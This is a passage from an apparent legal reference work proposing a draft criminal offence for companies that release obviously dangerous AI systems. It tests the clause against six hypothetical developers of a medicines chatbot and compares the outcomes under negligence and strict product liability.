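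Hindsight could also distort the verdict. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. A jury that has heard about a patient's death may think that 40 failures were an unmistakable warning, even if the firm also had dozens of worrying results that came to nothing. The judge could require the prosecution to present those other results, and could tell jurors to consider only the information the developer had before release, but neither step would remove the bias completely.

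Companies might also withdraw useful systems for fear of prosecution over a judgement that later looked wrong. The high threshold reduces this risk, and so would an official code specifying which results developers must act on. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on criminal liability for AI agents, suggests that developers could use compliance with industry standards to show they were not reckless. Under the hybrid standard, compliance would instead be evidence that a competent developer would not have found the danger obvious.

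The arguments for an objective offence justify fining companies but not imprisoning their staff. An individual should face prison only if the prosecution proves a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness. Corporate manslaughter already works this way. Only organisations can commit it, the penalty is a fine, and prosecutors must use other offences against individuals.

### A draft clause

The clause below is this reference's own illustration, modelled on section 2A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. No legislature has considered it.

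> (1) A company commits an offence if it releases an AI system, or keeps one available for use, when it would be obvious to a competent and careful developer of such systems that doing so would be dangerous. (2) Doing so is dangerous if it exposes people to a risk of death or serious injury far greater than a competent and careful developer would accept in a system of that kind. (3) The court must assume that the competent and careful developer knows (a) the facts that such a developer could be expected to know; (b) what the tests listed in the code of practice would have shown, whether or not the company ran them; and (c) any other fact, including a test result, that the prosecution proves the company knew. (4) A company knows a fact if a person whose job includes evaluating the system or approving its release knows it, has received a report of it, or suspects it and deliberately does not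 check. (5) The court may treat the code of practice as evidence of what a competent and careful developer would do or accept. (6) The penalty is a fine. No individual can be guilty of this offence, including as an accessory.

Subsection (1) covers faults that were present when the company released the system. After *Marchant*, the words "current state" would exclude those faults. The subsection also covers a developer that learns of a danger later and leaves the system running on its servers. Subsection (2) excludes the small risks that remain in any well-made product. It refers to what a careful developer "would accept", not what developers usually accept, so common bad practice in the industry could not lower the standard.

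Section 2A also covers serious damage to property, but the draft does not. Ormerod and Laird criticise the fact that a driver can be guilty of causing death by dangerous driving even if the only obvious danger was to property. Leaving property out avoids this problem, but the offence would then not cover an agent whose only obvious danger was that it would steal data or money.

A developer might argue that its system became dangerous only after someone else modified it. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, the developer would still be responsible for modifications it knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. The draft clause is narrower. If users could easily remove a downloadable model's safeguards, the developer would be guilty only if the resulting danger would have been obvious to a competent developer at the time.

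### Six developers

In each of the following cases, a company has released a medicines chatbot and a patient has been injured because the chatbot did not warn them. Assume that the code of practice requires the 2,000-conversation test, and that no competent developer would accept a 2% failure rate.

The first developer reads the result, recognises the danger and releases the chatbot anyway. That developer is guilty under the draft clause and would almost certainly lose a negligence claim. According to Fathom, which writes about AI governance, the court in *Garcia v Character Technologies* allowed a mother's negligence claim to proceed because she alleged that the chatbot's makers knew about its risks. A deliberate release should also increase the fine.

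The second developer gets the same result but sincerely decides that its test prompts were too difficult and that real users will be safe. It is not reckless, but it is guilty under the draft clause if a competent developer would have seen that the prompts were realistic. If competent developers could reasonably have reached the same conclusion, the danger was not obvious and the developer should be acquitted. It might still be liable in negligence for releasing the chatbot without checking whether the prompts really were too difficult.

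At the third company, the safety team knows about the 40 failures, but the managers who approve the release do not. Subsection (4) treats the team's knowledge as the company's, so the company is guilty. Without that subsection, it would probably escape conviction, even under the senior-manager rule. Corporate manslaughter would not reliably cover such a case. It applies only if someone dies and a substantial part of the failing lies in how senior management ran the company's activities, as Fairweather Law explains. A jury might find such a failing if the directors had given the safety team no way to report a bad result.

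The fourth developer skips the standard test. It would not be guilty under a word-for-word copy of section 2A, but it is guilty under subsection (3)(b) if the prosecution can prove that the test would have revealed an obvious danger. This conviction is the hardest to defend because nobody at the company knew about the fault. The justification is that the code set out exactly which test the company should run before exposing thousands of people to the risk.

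If Parliament found that too harsh, it could remove subsection (3)(b) and create a lesser offence of failing to run a required test. The fine would have to be large enough to make testing worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, a developer that faced no liability for an untested release saved £3 million on average by not testing, so if the regulator caught half of these developers, the fine would have to exceed £6 million.

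The fifth developer runs the standard test and gets a good result. It then tries an experimental method and discovers that the chatbot never warns about one rare but often fatal combination of drugs. If it releases the chatbot without fixing this, it is guilty, whereas a competitor that had not used the method would be innocent. The difference is fair because only the fifth developer knew it was endangering those patients. But this rule discourages extra testing, since the developer could have avoided prosecution by not looking. Prosecutors could reduce this effect by agreeing not to charge a developer that found such a fault in a system already in use, reported it promptly and blocked questions about the affected drugs while repairing it.

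The sixth developer supplies its chatbot to a pharmacy chain and discloses the 40 failures. If the chain agrees to have a pharmacist check every answer, a competent developer might reasonably see no obvious danger in supplying the chatbot. If the developer knows that the chain will offer the chatbot to the public unchanged, the developer is guilty, because disclosing the failures does not make the release safe. Convicting the chain would require a separate offence, based on the standard of a competent and careful deployer, because the draft clause applies the standard of a developer.

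Disclosure could help this developer more in negligence. A clear warning to a professional customer may be all that reasonable care requires, and the developer could argue that the pharmacy's informed decision to go ahead broke the chain of causation. Under strict liability, the warning to the pharmacy would not by itself protect the developer, because the patient never received it.

The table assumes that strict product liability covers the chatbot and that the court finds it defective.

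| Developer | Draft offence | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew and released | Guilty | Liable | Liable |
| Knew and misjudged the risk | Guilty, unless competent developers could have made the same judgement | Liable if a reasonable firm would have checked or fixed the fault | Liable |
| Staff knew, managers did not | Guilty | Liable | Liable |
| Skipped a standard test | Guilty if the test would have revealed an obvious danger | Liable if testing would have led a reasonable firm to prevent the injury | Liable |
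| Ran an unusual extra test and ignored the result | Guilty if the result made the danger obvious | Liable if a reasonable firm with that result would have prevented the injury | Probably liable, but the development risks defence is uncertain if only a secret method could reveal the fault |
| Told the deployer | Guilty if it knew that the deployer would not control the danger | Possibly not liable | Liable, perhaps together with the deployer |
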